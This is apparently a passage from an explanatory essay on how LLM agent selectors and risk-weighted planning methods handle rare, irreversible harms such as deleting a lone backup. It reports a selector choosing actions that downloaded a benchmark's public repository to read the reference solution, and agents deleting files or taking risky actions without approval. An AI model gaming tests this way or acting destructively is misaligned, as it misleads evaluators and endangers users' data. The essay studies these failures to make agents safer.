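Bhandari and colleagues used language models as selectors without special training for the role. They ran agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, four times each. K2-Horizon (375 billion parameters) and Qwen3.6 (35 billion) generated the candidates, and two stronger models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, selected among them. The researchers prompted the selectors to choose the candidate most likely to make "correct, genuine progress" on the task, to prefer concrete, verifiable actions, and to penalise repeated failures and premature submissions. The prompt didn't mention damage or whether the agent could undo an action.

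The table gives pass rates averaged over the two selectors. The last column gives the total number of tokens the generator and selector wrote, relative to the number the same generator wrote without a selector.

| Generator | Candidates per turn | Pass rate | Turns per attempt | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3% | 70 | 1× |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9% | 41 | 3.6–3.9× |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7% | 34–37 | 5.6–6.3× |
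| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5% | 65 | 1× |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8% | 40–41 | 5.2–5.7× |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2% | 34 | 8.2–8.7× |

Selection reduced different kinds of failure in the two generators. K2-Horizon ran out of context, the text it can take into account at once, in 4.2% of attempts without a selector and in almost none when a selector chose among eight candidates. Qwen3.6 submitted wrong work in 44.9% of attempts without a selector and 34.6% with one.

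Bhandari and colleagues also derive a condition for when this kind of selection helps. The value of an action is the average reward the generator would earn if it took that action and then continued alone. Let g be the difference between the average value of the best of N candidates and the average value of a single sample. Let ε be the average amount by which the selector's choice falls short of the best candidate. The change in total reward is then proportional to

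average of (g − ε),

taken over the situations the agent meets when it uses the selector. A selector can therefore make many mistakes and still improve the results, provided that they cost less than the extra candidates gain. But the formula counts only what the reward counts. If the reward is passing the task's tests, an action that passes them and also destroys an unrelated file adds nothing to ε.

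### The random-draw comparison

Bhandari and colleagues measured what the selectors favoured by comparing each chosen action with a random draw from the same candidates. For example, if three of eight candidates only read files, a random draw would pick one of them 37.5% of the time. The selector's preference for such actions is the rate at which it chose them minus the rate expected from a random draw, averaged over all turns.

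The random-draw comparison isolates this preference because the situation and the candidates are the same and only the choice differs. Comparing runs with and without a selector would not isolate it, because each chosen action changes what the agent sees next and therefore what the generator proposes. For example, an agent that has already edited a file may need to read less, so the share of reading could fall even if the selector neither favored nor avoided reading.

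Both selectors showed a statistically significant preference for editing, testing and installing packages over only reading files, with both generators and both numbers of candidates.

The labels make the loss of caution look somewhat larger than it is. Software assigned them by matching patterns in the commands, and an action had to consist entirely of known reading commands to count as read-only. The selectors also favoured longer actions that chained several commands together. A single action that looked for a second backup and deleted the folder only if it found one would count as a file operation, not an inspection. Some inspections that seem to disappear may therefore survive as part of a larger action.

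The selectors also don't seem to have rejected inspection itself. In one Qwen3.6 run, after a repository test failed, five of the eight candidates went back to testing features that already worked. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash picked a candidate that read the failing code instead, and the run passed.

### What less inspection means for safety

The other measurements don't show that the agents became less careful. Much inspection is wasteful. In the C program task, for example, one run without a selector kept probing the compiled program until it ran out of context. Bhandari and colleagues' judge, which flagged looping on 36 harder tasks, also looked for other problems. The table gives the approximate share of attempts with each problem, first without a selector and then with four and eight candidates.

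| Problem | K2-Horizon: none, 4, 8 | Qwen3.6: none, 4, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Looping | 24%, 10%, 8% | 42%, 26%, 24% |
| Insufficient testing | 11%, 13%, 7% | 49%, 30%, 30% |
| Risky actions without approval | 3%, 4%, 4% | 10%, 3%, 3% |
| Overwriting or deleting without checking | 6%, 4%, 5% | 11%, 10%, 3% |
| Not inspecting relevant code or documents | 3%, 4%, 6% | 26%, 26%, 16% |

The fall in looping was significant for both generators, and the improvement in testing was significant for Qwen3.6. None of the changes in the last three rows was significant. For Qwen3.6 they suggest more care, if anything, although its selectors also chose fewer read-only actions.

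However, these figures can't rule out rare accidents. Each generator had 36 attempts without a selector and 72 for each number of candidates, so 3% of the 36 is about one attempt. Even if none of 72 attempts had caused a serious accident, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4%, twice the chance of disaster in the disk-space example. The tasks also ran in sandboxes, and damage lowered the pass rate only if it made a test fail. Better testing does make the agent more careful, but testing after a deletion can't restore the only copy of a file.

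Selecting for progress can also reward shortcuts. In one task, a selector repeatedly picked actions that downloaded the benchmark's public repository and read the reference solution. This was rare. A judge flagged cheating of any kind in 0.7% of passing attempts made with a selector and 0.9% of those made without one.

### Instructions that discount inspection

*Mid-Harness*, a concurrent study by Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), shows that results depend heavily on the selector's ability. A small model, TMAX-9B, solved 50.0% of 98 terminal tasks alone. Sampling eight actions per turn and running the first that the system could parse gave 49.7%, so extra candidates did not help without a selector. TMAX-9B reached 51.0% when it chose from the list of eight itself and 54.8% when it compared them in pairs, though that gain could be due to chance. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the selector, TMAX-9B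 reached 68.0%. The better actions were evidently already among the candidates, and the weaker selector often failed to choose them.

Their prompts discourage inspection more openly than the one Bhandari and colleagues used. They instruct the selector to prefer actions that move the state towards completion over ones that "only produce more observations", and to inspect only when doing so resolves a specific unknown needed for the next fix. This is sensible advice for an agent that keeps rereading the same files. The prompts for scoring single actions and pairs also give destructive actions the lowest score, but none of the prompts has a criterion for whether the agent could undo an action.

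One failed run shows how such an instruction can go wrong. The task gave a rule for choosing one name from a group of aliases, but its worked example contradicted the rule. Some candidates investigated the conflict, while another rewrote the program based on a guess. The selector scored the guess 6 out of 10, even though it wrote that the guess "may be incorrect". It scored one of the investigations 2 because investigating didn't change the program. The guess was wrong, and the run failed one of the task's 12 tests. Kang and colleagues chose this run to illustrate an error, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

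In both studies, the selector received the proposed commands but not the generator's private reasoning. This could make it even less likely to choose precautions. For example, if a candidate lists the files on another drive to look for a second backup, the selector receives only a command that lists files. A developer could have each candidate include a short statement of what it is checking and why, though neither study tested this.

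Kang and colleagues caution that an agent's success on tasks doesn't establish that its commands are safe. They recommend using selection in addition to restricted permissions and human approval for sensitive or irreversible actions.

### Three instructions for the backup folder

Suppose the selector in the disk-space example has to choose the candidate that makes the most progress. On Kang and colleagues' ten-point scale for single actions, marginal information scores 3 or 4, strong progress with limited risk scores 7 or 8, and a destructive action scores 0. A selector that took the folder for an ordinary leftover would probably give deletion a 7 or 8 and a command that only looks for another backup a 3 or 4. If it noticed, without being told to look for danger, that the deletion could be destructive, the ranking would reverse.

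The check is more likely to be selected if the candidate is a single command that looks for another backup and deletes the folder only if it finds one. This frees the space in 98% of cases, so even a selector that rewards progress may accept it.

An instruction to pick the safest action has the opposite problem. Declining the request never destroys a backup, so it looks at least as safe as checking. But if a full disk is a loss of 50 units for the user, declining is worse than deleting at once, which has an expected loss of 20.

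Instructing the selector to pick the option with the lowest expected loss makes it account for all these losses. With a 2% chance that this is the only backup, it compares expected losses of 20 for deleting, 5 for checking and 50 for declining, and picks the check. Its probability estimate only has to be on the right side of the 0.5% break-even point between deleting and checking. If it wrongly put the chance at 0.3%, deleting would appear to have an expected loss of only 3, and the selector would choose to delete.

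The next table compares average losses under different rules with 11 samples. The middle column is for a model that proposes the check in 10% of its samples, and the last column is for one that proposes it in 70%. The "progress" selector always prefers immediate deletion, and the "expected loss" selector always prefers the check.

| Rule | Check in 10% of samples | Check in 70% of samples |
|---|---|---|
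| Act on one sample | 18.5 | 9.5 |
| Majority vote | 20.0 | 6.2 |
| Selector for progress | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Selector for expected loss | 9.7 | 5.0 |

When the check is rare, the progress selector does no worse than a vote. The difference is larger when the model is usually careful, because the selector then picks the one careless candidate in nearly every pool, and the average loss is about twice that of acting on a single sample. Real selectors will be less consistent than those in this calculation, which also treats deletion as irreversible. The extra loss would be much smaller for actions the agent can undo.

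### Selecting for safety

In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) made safety part of the selection. Their agent first writes three to five safety constraints for the task, such as not deleting protected files. It then generates several candidates, combines the better ones and alters the worse ones to produce more. GPT-4o ranks the resulting pool for both safety and effectiveness, and the agent stops if every candidate violates the constraints.

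They tested this on ToolEmu, a set of tasks with simulated tools where mistakes could leak private data or lose money. With GPT-4 as the agent, selecting for safety cut the rate of unsafe behaviour from 22.2% to 7.0% and only slightly lowered the helpfulness score, from 7.57 to 7.28. A competing method, which has the model check its own output for harm, also reached 7.0%, but its helpfulness score was only 4.17.

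It is less clear how much of the improvement came from selection. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 behaved unsafely in 2.1% of cases with the written constraints alone, 2.8% with the candidate search alone, and 0.7% with both. The configuration with both had a rate of 7.0% in the main results, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The models are also several years old, and GPT-4 itself judged which behaviour was unsafe.

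The option to stop matters because ordinary best-of-N always returns a candidate, even when all are bad. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) similarly lets a robot decline all of its sampled movements. *CASEL* (2026) comes closer to a rule of lowest expected loss. It weights the risk of each proposed tool call by its consequences, then picks the least demanding way to handle the call that suits how reversible the action is. CASEL decides how to handle a single proposal, but a selector could rank a whole pool by the same kind of weighted risk.

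None of these studies gave a language model selector the same candidates under two different instructions, for example one covering only progress and one that also mentioned irreversible harm. Such a test would take little compute, since it could reuse recorded candidates without running them.

Even a selector with the right objective can fail if its predictions are wrong. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested this with a simulated robot arm on 60 tasks, some of them near human hands. The selector simulated each candidate movement and gave equal weight to progress and safety. With an accurate simulator, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 cut the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With errors added to the selector's simulator, the share fell only to 9.1%. On one group of tasks around people,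 which they picked out as a clear case, increasing the number of candidates from 30 to 75 raised the share from 10% to 18%.

They also tried a stricter rule that chose the movement with the most progress among those the simulator predicted to be safe. In the same recorded situations, unsafe choices rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. A larger pool contains more dangerous movements that the simulator wrongly predicts to be safe, and the rule picks such a movement whenever it scores best on progress. Choosing at random among the high-scoring candidates, with better ones more likely, reduced violations under some kinds of error, but no single setting worked best for all of them.

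The same thing can happen with the backup folder. Suppose the true loss is 20 units from deletion and 5 from checking. The selector estimates the loss from checking exactly, but estimates the loss from each of the ten deletion candidates separately, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10 units. Each deletion candidate then has about a 7% chance of an estimate below 5, and there is a 50% chance that at least one of the ten estimates falls below 5. The agent would delete the folder in half of such requests, even though the selector has the right instruction and makes no systematic error.

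If the system groups the ten candidates that propose the same option and averages their estimates, the standard deviation falls to about 3, and the chance of choosing deletion drops to roughly one in a million. This works only if the errors are independent. If all ten estimates rely on the same misread log, their average will be just as wrong.

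## Weighting scenarios by their consequences

As the disk-space example showed, a selector that compares expected losses still chooses wrongly if the unlikely scenario is missing from the calculation. Engineers in robotics, finance and power systems have worked on this problem for decades, because they also have to represent an uncertain future with a limited number of samples. They usually choose which scenarios to keep by the size of the loss as well as by probability. They built these methods for planners with explicit numerical losses, and none of the experiments below involved a language model, so extending the results to language-model agents is an inference.

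### Tracking unlikely states

A robot seldom knows its exact state, such as where it is or whether a wheel has jammed. A *particle filter* represents this uncertainty with a set of possible states, called particles. If 300 of 1,000 particles place the robot in the corridor, the estimated probability that it is there is 30%.

With each new sensor reading, the filter builds a new set of particles. It picks particles at random from the old set and moves each one to a possible next state, given the command the robot has just carried out. It then weights each particle by how probable the actual reading would be in that state. Finally, it *resamples*, drawing the new set in proportion to the weights, so particles that fit the reading are copied and most of the others are dropped.

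Resampling can lose a rare state altogether. In a filter with 1,000 particles, a state with a probability of 0.1% gets one particle on average and has a 37% chance of getting none. The filter can then recover the state only if a later move produces it again. Thrun, Langford and Verma (2001), in *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters*, give the example of a space shuttle. Engine failures are extremely unlikely, but the mission could fail if the filter doesn't track one.

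Their filter draws each state x in proportion to r(x) × p(x), where p(x) is the probability of the state given the data so far and r(x) measures the risk of losing track of it. Apart from drawing the first set this way, the only change to the algorithm is in the weight, which becomes

w = [r(xₜ) / r(xₜ₋₁)] × p(zₜ | xₜ).

Here xₜ₋₁ is the particle's old state, xₜ is its new state and zₜ is the sensor reading. The old set already overrepresents risky states by a factor of r(xₜ₋₁). Dividing by that factor removes the old emphasis, and multiplying by r(xₜ) adds the new one. Without the division, a particle that stayed in a state with ten times the usual risk would gain a factor of ten at every reading, or 1,000 after three.

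The risk function compares two expected future costs:

r(x) = (cost from x if the robot has lost track) − (cost from x if it knows its state).

To calculate these, Thrun and colleagues assume that a robot that knows its state takes the best action, while one that has lost track of its state takes a mixture of random actions and the worst possible one. A state therefore counts as risky when being wrong about it leads to a much worse outcome. A state where the outcome is equally bad whatever the robot does gets no extra particles, because tracking it would not help.

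They tested the filter with sensor data from Pearl, a robot that assisted residents of a home for the elderly. Parts of the crowded dining room were off limits because the robot could have hurt someone there. In the test, the robot was suddenly in an unknown place and had to work out where it was, while a simple planner used whichever position seemed most likely. Over 20 runs, the robot crossed into a forbidden area an average of 96.1 times with the plain filter and 57.4 times with the risk-sensitive one, which needed almost the same amount of computation.

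The new filter also needed fewer readings to find the robot's position in three places, all in high-risk areas. In the hardest, it needed 203 instead of 301. Since the total number of particles stays the same, fewer remain for low-risk areas, and the robot may well recover more slowly there.

The second test used a simulated planetary rover. One wheel jammed against a rock and came free, and later a gear broke on another wheel. The two faults produced very similar sensor readings. With 1,000 particles, the risk-sensitive filter identified the faults almost without error, whereas the plain filter still made errors with 100,000. Thrun and colleagues tuned the loss function for this test by hand, so it encoded which faults mattered. That advantage partly explains why the risk-sensitive filter did better with a hundredth of the particles.

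### Sampling the rare event on purpose

The risk-sensitive filter draws some states more often than they occur. *Importance sampling* does this in a way that still gives correct averages. Suppose we want the average of a loss f(s) over scenarios that occur with probability p(s). We can draw n scenarios from a different distribution, q(s), and give each a weight that corrects for the change:

estimated average = (1/n) × Σ f(sᵢ) × p(sᵢ)/q(sᵢ).

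A scenario drawn ten times too often counts one-tenth as much.

In an invented example, a self-driving car is about to pass a parked bus, and there is a 0.1% chance that a pedestrian will step out from behind it. If the car keeps its speed, the loss is 10,000 units when the pedestrian appears and zero otherwise, so the expected loss is 10. Slowing down prevents the accident and results in a loss of 3 either way, so the car should slow down. But if the planner draws 100 ordinary samples, there is a 90% chance that none of them includes the pedestrian, in which case keeping speed appears to result in no loss. If one sample does include the pedestrian, the estimated loss is 100, ten times the true figure.

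*Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) gives the size of this error. When m samples are used to estimate a small probability p, the typical relative error is about 1/√(m × p). For the pedestrian, reducing it to 10% would take 100,000 samples.

Now suppose the planner draws the pedestrian in half of its samples. Each of these gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each of the others gets 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If 50 of 100 samples include the pedestrian, the estimate is

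50 × 10,000 × 0.002 / 100 = 10.

The number of pedestrian samples varies slightly between draws, so the estimate has a standard deviation of 1 unit, compared with about 32 for ordinary sampling.

The best q draws each scenario in proportion to its probability times the size of its loss. In this example it would draw the pedestrian every time, and the estimate would always be exactly 10. However, calculating the best q generally requires the average that the planner is trying to estimate, so in practice the planner has to guess q.

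A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. If every sample included the pedestrian, this variant would wrongly give an expected loss of 10,000, because no sample would represent the other 99.9% of cases. The variant therefore needs q to be above zero wherever p is, while the first formula needs this only for scenarios where the loss isn't zero.

*Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to robots that make a series of decisions without knowing their exact state. The method, which dates from a 2016 version of the paper, builds on DESPOT, a planner that looks ahead by simulating scenarios. Each scenario consists of a starting state and a list of random numbers that determine every later chance event, so the planner can try different actions with the same random numbers.

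Planning this way takes much less computation. With 3 actions, 10 observations and 5 steps, the full tree of possibilities has about 3⁵ × 10⁵, or 24 million, end points. With 500 scenarios, DESPOT has to consider about 3⁵ × 500, or 120,000. But a one-in-a-thousand event will be absent from all 500 scenarios 61% of the time.

The new planner, IS-DESPOT, draws dangerous scenarios more often and multiplies each simulated reward by the p/q of all events up to that point. It also subtracts a small penalty for plan size, because a large plan can fit the sampled scenarios too closely. Luo and colleagues prove that IS-DESPOT keeps DESPOT's guarantee of near-optimal plans for any reasonable q. In experiments, it performed significantly better on tasks where critical events are rare.

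Choosing q by hand takes detailed knowledge of the task, so they also developed a method for learning it in advance. A poor q can cause large errors over a long sequence because the weights multiply. If q doubles the probability of each of ten successive events, a scenario that contains all ten gets a weight of 1/1,024.

Importance sampling gives a better estimate of expected loss, but it doesn't make a planner more cautious. A planner that minimises expected loss will still choose a plan with a small chance of disaster if taking the precaution would increase that loss.

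### The average of the worst cases

Planners that should give disasters more weight than that often use *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases. The 95% CVaR is the average over the worst 5% of outcomes. A related measure, the 95% *value-at-risk*, is the loss at the point where that worst 5% begins. If F⁻¹(u) is the loss that a share u of outcomes does not exceed, then

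CVaR = 1/(1 − β) × ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from β to 1,

and β = 0.95 for the 95% level.

A decision might face 100 equally likely scenarios, with a loss of 1 in 97 of them, 5 in two, and 100 in one. The mean loss is (97 × 1 + 2 × 5 + 100) / 100 = 2.07. The CVaR for the worst 5% is the mean of the five largest losses, (100 + 5 + 5 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 22.4. A system might then shorten the list by merging similar scenarios, and replace the worst one with a neighbour whose loss is 5.

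| Measure | All 100 scenarios | Worst one replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.07 | 1.12 |
| 95% value-at-risk | 1 | 1 |
| 95% CVaR | 22.4 | 3.4 |

Changing one scenario in a hundred cuts the mean by almost half and the CVaR by 85%. The value-at-risk stays the same because it doesn't depend on how bad outcomes are beyond the threshold.

The replacement can also reverse a decision. Suppose a precaution would make the cost 4 in every scenario, so its mean and CVaR are both 4. With the full list, a planner that minimises CVaR takes the precaution, since the CVaR without it is 22.4. With the shortened list, the CVaR without it is only 3.4, so the planner rejects the precaution. A planner that minimises the mean would reject it with either list.

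Fairbrother, Turner and Wallace (2018) explain in *Problem-driven scenario generation* that the mean suits a decision that will be repeated many times, because individual losses even out. A tail measure such as CVaR suits decisions that are made only once or a few times and where a large loss could mean bankruptcy. An agent repeats many of its routine actions, so the mean suits those, but a tail measure is more suitable for deciding whether to delete a company's only database.

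### Which scenarios can be merged

CVaR depends only on the worst outcomes, so a planner can simplify the scenarios that never produce them. Fairbrother and colleagues define a *risk region* containing every scenario whose loss falls in the worst 5% for at least one possible decision. A planner can merge all the scenarios outside this region into a single one with their combined probability, without changing the CVaR of any decision.

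This holds because an outcome can change below the threshold without affecting the average above it. The merged scenario must stay outside the risk region. It always does if it is the mean of the scenarios it replaces and the loss is a convex function of the uncertain quantities. The theorem also has a technical condition that rules out some odd cases at the threshold.

In the example above, the 97 scenarios that cost 1 could be merged into one with a probability of 97%, leaving four scenarios that give the same CVaR of 22.4. But those costs are for a single decision, and another decision may have high costs in different scenarios. If a driver can take either a bridge or a tunnel, the planner has to keep both closures because each ruins a different route. If the tunnel isn't an option, its closure can go into the merged scenario. In general, the fewer decisions a planner can choose from,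 the fewer scenarios it has to keep.

Fairbrother and colleagues build a list of scenarios by drawing samples until the desired number fall inside the risk region, then averaging the samples outside it into one scenario. If 95% of the probability lies outside the region, getting 100 scenarios inside it takes 2,000 draws on average. The resulting list represents the worst cases about as well as 2,000 ordinary samples would.

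They tested this on choosing the share portfolio with the lowest CVaR for a required return, using monthly data for five and then ten companies from the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. They chose a version of the problem whose best portfolio they could calculate exactly. For each list length, they built 100 lists with each method. Portfolios from the new method were closer to the best one and varied less than those from ordinary sampling.

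However, merging all the scenarios outside the region can distort the mean loss. Suppose demand for a product is equally likely to be 0 or 10 units, and each unit above 8 adds a loss of 1. The average loss is 1, but merging the two scenarios into a demand of 5 gives a loss of 0. If both the mean and the worst cases matter, the planner should keep several scenarios outside the region. Fairbrother and colleagues suggest using clustering to choose them.

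The region is also hard to find. It depends on the loss function, the probabilities and the set of allowed decisions, and it can be described exactly only for special classes of problem. The saving shrinks as the number of uncertain quantities grows, because more scenarios are among the worst for some decision.

### Choosing scenarios by their effect on the decision

Another approach reduces a long list of scenarios to a short one that leads to nearly the same decision. *An Iterative Problem-Driven Scenario Reduction Framework* (Zhuang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares this with standard clustering, which groups scenarios that look alike, much as path clustering does with traffic forecasts.

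Their method starts with a rough short list, which can come from k-means, and finds the best decision for it. It then calculates that decision's cost in every scenario on the long list. Next it picks a new short list, with a probability for each entry, so that the decision's total cost on the new list is as close as possible to its cost on the long list. It finds the best decision for the new short list and repeats the process. At the end it keeps the short list whose decision did best on the long list. Every scenario it keeps comes from the long list and is not an average of several.

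The test case was a virtual power plant, which runs a wind farm and a battery as one supplier. The operator decides how much power to trade for each quarter-hour of the next day, without knowing demand or prices, and pays for any difference later. The objective was the mean cost plus half the 95% CVaR. Zhuang and colleagues measured the optimality gap, which is how much worse the decision from the short list was than the best possible decision when both were scored on the full list.

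When they reduced 100 scenarios to 10, the gap was 0.50% for their method and 6.83% for hierarchical clustering. Removing one of the ten scenarios, which had a probability of only 1%, raised the gap by 0.52 percentage points, more than the 0.45 points from removing the most probable scenario, at 30%.

They then reduced 400 scenarios to 20 and counted how many of the 19 worst cases remained on the list.

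| Method | Worst cases kept, out of 19 | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Problem-driven reduction | 3 | 0.73% |
| Five clustering methods | 0 | 1.37% to 2.74% |
| A method that selects mainly worst cases | 9 | 8.86% |

All five clustering methods dropped every one of the worst cases, the clearest measurement here of ordinary grouping removing rare and costly scenarios. Their decisions were only slightly worse, though, so the loss did limited harm in this problem. The method that kept the largest share of the worst cases, nine of 19, led to by far the worst decision because it neglected the ordinary costs that make up most of the mean. Keeping many of the worst cases is therefore a poor goal in itself. A few were enough when the list also represented the ordinary cases and gave every case a suitable probability.

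This result comes from one problem with one set of costs, and the method's own developers made the comparison. The time saved also depends on the problem. Solving the full version with 400 scenarios took nearly four minutes, and choosing which 20 to keep took up to 35 seconds. The gain should be larger for problems too big to solve in full.

### One first action, several later plans

The planners described so far make one decision for all the scenarios on their list. But a vehicle or an agent can often wait before committing, so in *contingency planning* the planner chooses one action for the next moment and prepares a separate plan for each future that may follow.

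Suppose there is a 5% chance that an oncoming car will turn across the road. Braking now gives a loss of 4 whatever happens. Driving on regardless gives a loss of 0 if the other car waits and 200 if it turns, so the expected loss is 10. A planner that has to commit now will therefore brake. A contingency planner can hold its speed for one second, then brake hard if the other car turns, with a loss of 20, or drive on if it doesn't, with no loss. Its expected loss is 0.05 × 20 = 1.

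This works only if the car can tell which future is happening while it can still stop. If it recognised the turn in time in only half the cases, the expected loss would be 0.05 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 200) = 5.5, and braking at once would be better.

Cui, Casas and colleagues, in *LookOut*, built such a planner at Uber's self-driving unit. It predicts 15 futures for the whole scene. Training rewards the forecaster for predicting futures that call for different responses from the self-driving car, so it doesn't spend its 15 predictions on distant vehicles that make no difference. A separate model estimates how likely each future is. The planner then picks the first action a that minimises

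max over i of c(a, Yᵢ) + Σ pᵢ × g(a, Yᵢ).

Here Yᵢ is future i, pᵢ is its probability, c is the cost of the first action in that future, and g is the cost of the best plan that can follow. The first term protects the car against the worst case, however unlikely, but only for the next moment. The second term averages later costs, so an improbable danger several seconds away has only a small effect. Planning for the worst case over the whole journey would make the car brake hard for very unlikely events.

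Cui and colleagues tested the system in simulations of about 18 seconds, based on difficult situations from real drives. They also removed or replaced one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Runs with a collision | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 7.93% | 62.7 m |
| One plan for all the futures | 12.80% | 55.9 m |
| No reward for futures that change the car's plan | 10.98% | 68.8 m |
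| All futures treated as equally likely | 9.15% | 60.2 m |

With the same forecasts, separate later plans led to fewer collisions and more progress than a single plan. The car didn't have to give up speed for safety here, because it could put off braking until it knew more. However, the collision counts are small. The reported rates are all consistent with 164 simulations, so the first two rows would represent 13 and 21 runs with a collision, and the first and last rows would differ by only two runs.

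*RACP*, a newer planner by Mustafa and colleagues (2025), also updates the probabilities while driving. Each time it observes the other car, it multiplies the probability of each possible intention by how likely the observed movement is under that intention, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the probability of a turn starts at 5% and the latest movement is ten times as likely for a car that is turning as for one that isn't, the probability rises to 34%. The planner also rejects any plan whose risk, defined as the probability of a collision times its severity, exceeds a limit.

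In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre with 30 different starting positions, a planner that considered only the other driver's most likely behaviour was the fastest but sometimes crashed. A planner that looked for a single plan safe against every behaviour never overtook. RACP overtook without a collision, and sooner than the same planner without the updates.

It matters a great deal when the plans separate. Mustafa and colleagues ran 100 tests at a simulated junction for each possible separation time. When the plans separated after two seconds or less, the car sometimes had no option left within the risk limit. Separating late removed most of the advantage, because nearly the whole plan had to suit every future.

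The number of futures is another difficulty. If each of five vehicles can yield, behave neutrally or push ahead, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Huang, Yang and colleagues note in *CogDrive* (2026) that such trees of plans grow exponentially with the number of vehicles and the time ahead. Their planner considers only the nearest vehicles. It also makes the first part, which all the plans share, last longer than the interval between plans, so the car always has a safe course until the next plan is ready. They report stable driving in simulated merges and intersections. But leaving out the other vehicles is also a selection step, and it could remove a rare danger posed by one of them.

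### What each method has to know

These methods save computation by using information that someone has to supply beforehand.

| Method | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|
| Risk-sensitive particle filter | How states change, what the sensors would show in each state, and what each action costs there |
| Importance sampling | The probability of each simulated event, and a rough idea of which events are costly |
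| Risk region | The loss function, the probabilities and every allowed decision |
| Problem-driven reduction | A long list of scenarios with probabilities, a cost function, and a way to find the best decision for a short list |
| Contingency planning | Distinct futures with probabilities, their costs, and when the planner will be able to tell them apart |

Importance sampling is least affected by a wrong guess about where the danger lies. A poor q makes the estimate noisier, but the weights still correct the average as long as q gives every possible scenario some chance of being sampled. Risk regions have the strictest requirements, because leaving out one allowed decision can make the region too small. Contingency planning relies heavily on the probabilities assigned to the futures, and Mustafa and colleagues describe these probabilities as "usually of a bad quality" when they come straight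 from a prediction model.

A language-model agent rarely has any of these inputs in numerical form. Its developer could still use a simple version: the model lists a few ways an action could go badly, with a rough probability and severity for each, and the selector receives that list along with the candidates. Contingency planning may be the easiest to adapt, since agents already work step by step and can often begin with something they can undo. The driving and power-plant results don't show whether language models can estimate these probabilities and severities well enough.

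### When the model leaves out a danger

Weighting by cost can make a planner more likely to miss a danger that the cost model doesn't include. Suppose a robot has two possible faults, A and B, each with a probability of 1%. Its designers know that A is serious and give it a risk of 1,000. They don't know that B is also serious, so they give it a risk of 1, the same as normal operation. Multiplying risk by probability gives A a weight of 10, B a weight of 0.01 and normal operation a weight of 0.98, so B's share of the total falls from 1% to about 0.09%.

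A plain particle filter with 1,000 particles would give B ten on average and would almost never lose it. The risk-sensitive filter gives 91% of its particles to fault A and an average of 0.9 particles to B, with a 40% chance that B gets none. The plain filter doesn't take costs into account, but this also means it doesn't give fewer particles to dangers that nobody has recognised.

One safeguard is to draw half the particles in proportion to risk and the other half by probability alone. The chance of losing B then falls to about 0.4%, and A still has several hundred particles. In importance sampling, the same mixture keeps every weight at or below 2, because q is never less than half of p. The mixture protects the estimate of what is happening, so the robot could still detect fault B, but it doesn't correct the costs. A planner that treats B as harmless will still not take precautions against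 it.

CVaR has the same limitation. If the model wrongly assigns a cost of 1 to the scenario that costs 100, the 95% CVaR falls from 22.4 to 2.6. The optimality gap that Zhuang and colleagues use would not reveal the mistake, because it is calculated from the same costs for both the short and the long list.

Errors in the risk region also tend to make a decision look safer than it is. In a follow-up paper, *Scenario generation for single-period portfolio selection problems with tail risk measures* (2018), Fairbrother and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, using an approximate region that omits some of the worst outcomes can lower the calculated value-at-risk and CVaR but never raise them. When it is unclear whether a scenario belongs in the region, keeping it takes some extra computation, but merging it may hide a loss.

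### When emphasis becomes probability

The opposite error is to keep the dangerous scenarios without correcting for the fact that the planner drew them more often than they occur. In the parked bus example, half the samples include a pedestrian. Without the weights, the planner would put the chance of an accident at 50% and the expected loss from keeping its speed at 5,000, when the true figure is 10. The particle filter needs a similar correction. In the two-fault example, A holds 91% of the particles but has a probability of 1%, so recovering the real probabilities requires dividing each particle's weight by its risk and rescaling.

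Cui and colleagues tested this mistake directly by treating all 15 predicted futures as equally likely. Their forecaster deliberately predicts unusual futures, so equal weights give rare dangers too much influence. The car made less progress, which they attribute to unnecessary early braking, and it was no safer. It had slightly more collisions, although a difference of about two runs could easily be chance.

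A developer could easily make the same mistake with a language model. If a prompt asks for ten ways a command could go wrong, the answer will contain ten failures, however reliable the command is. The list is useful for finding scenarios, but their probabilities have to come from another source, such as records of how often similar commands have failed.

The error can also go unnoticed for a long time. Slowing down for the bus incurs a loss of 3 units, which is worthwhile whether the expected loss of driving on is 10 or 5,000. The two figures lead to different decisions only when the loss from a precaution falls between them, as with a detour that loses 50. A test that includes only precautions with small losses would therefore not reveal that the planner is using the wrong probabilities.

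## Letting a rare warning stop or delay an action

Keeping a cautious option matters only if it can change what the agent does next. In the disk-space example, one of 11 candidates proposes checking for another backup, and the developer has to decide what a single such candidate can trigger. If it has no effect, the agent deletes the folder, but if it always stops the task, the agent will often stop unnecessarily, because most rare candidates are mistakes.

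### From a reserved place to a full stop

The mildest measure is to reserve a place for the best cautious option. For example, a system that cuts 11 candidates to four before a selector or a person chooses can fill three places by score and keep the fourth for that option. This causes no delay, but it doesn't help when only one candidate goes forward.

A firmer rule requires the agent to answer the objection behind the cautious option. Here the objection is that the folder might be the only backup, so the agent can delete it only after naming another copy and its location. A promise to be careful would not count. The rule suits dangers that depend on a fact the agent already has in its records.

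If the records don't settle the matter, the agent can run a quick check that changes nothing, such as listing the files on another drive. It can also choose an action it can undo, such as moving the folder to another drive, which keeps later choices open as a contingency plan does. It can ask a person about intentions or permission, which it can't determine from files. If the action is irreversible and the agent can neither check nor get a reply in time, it should stop.

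Waiting can do harm too. If the disk is about to fill up and crash a database, a reply the next morning comes too late.

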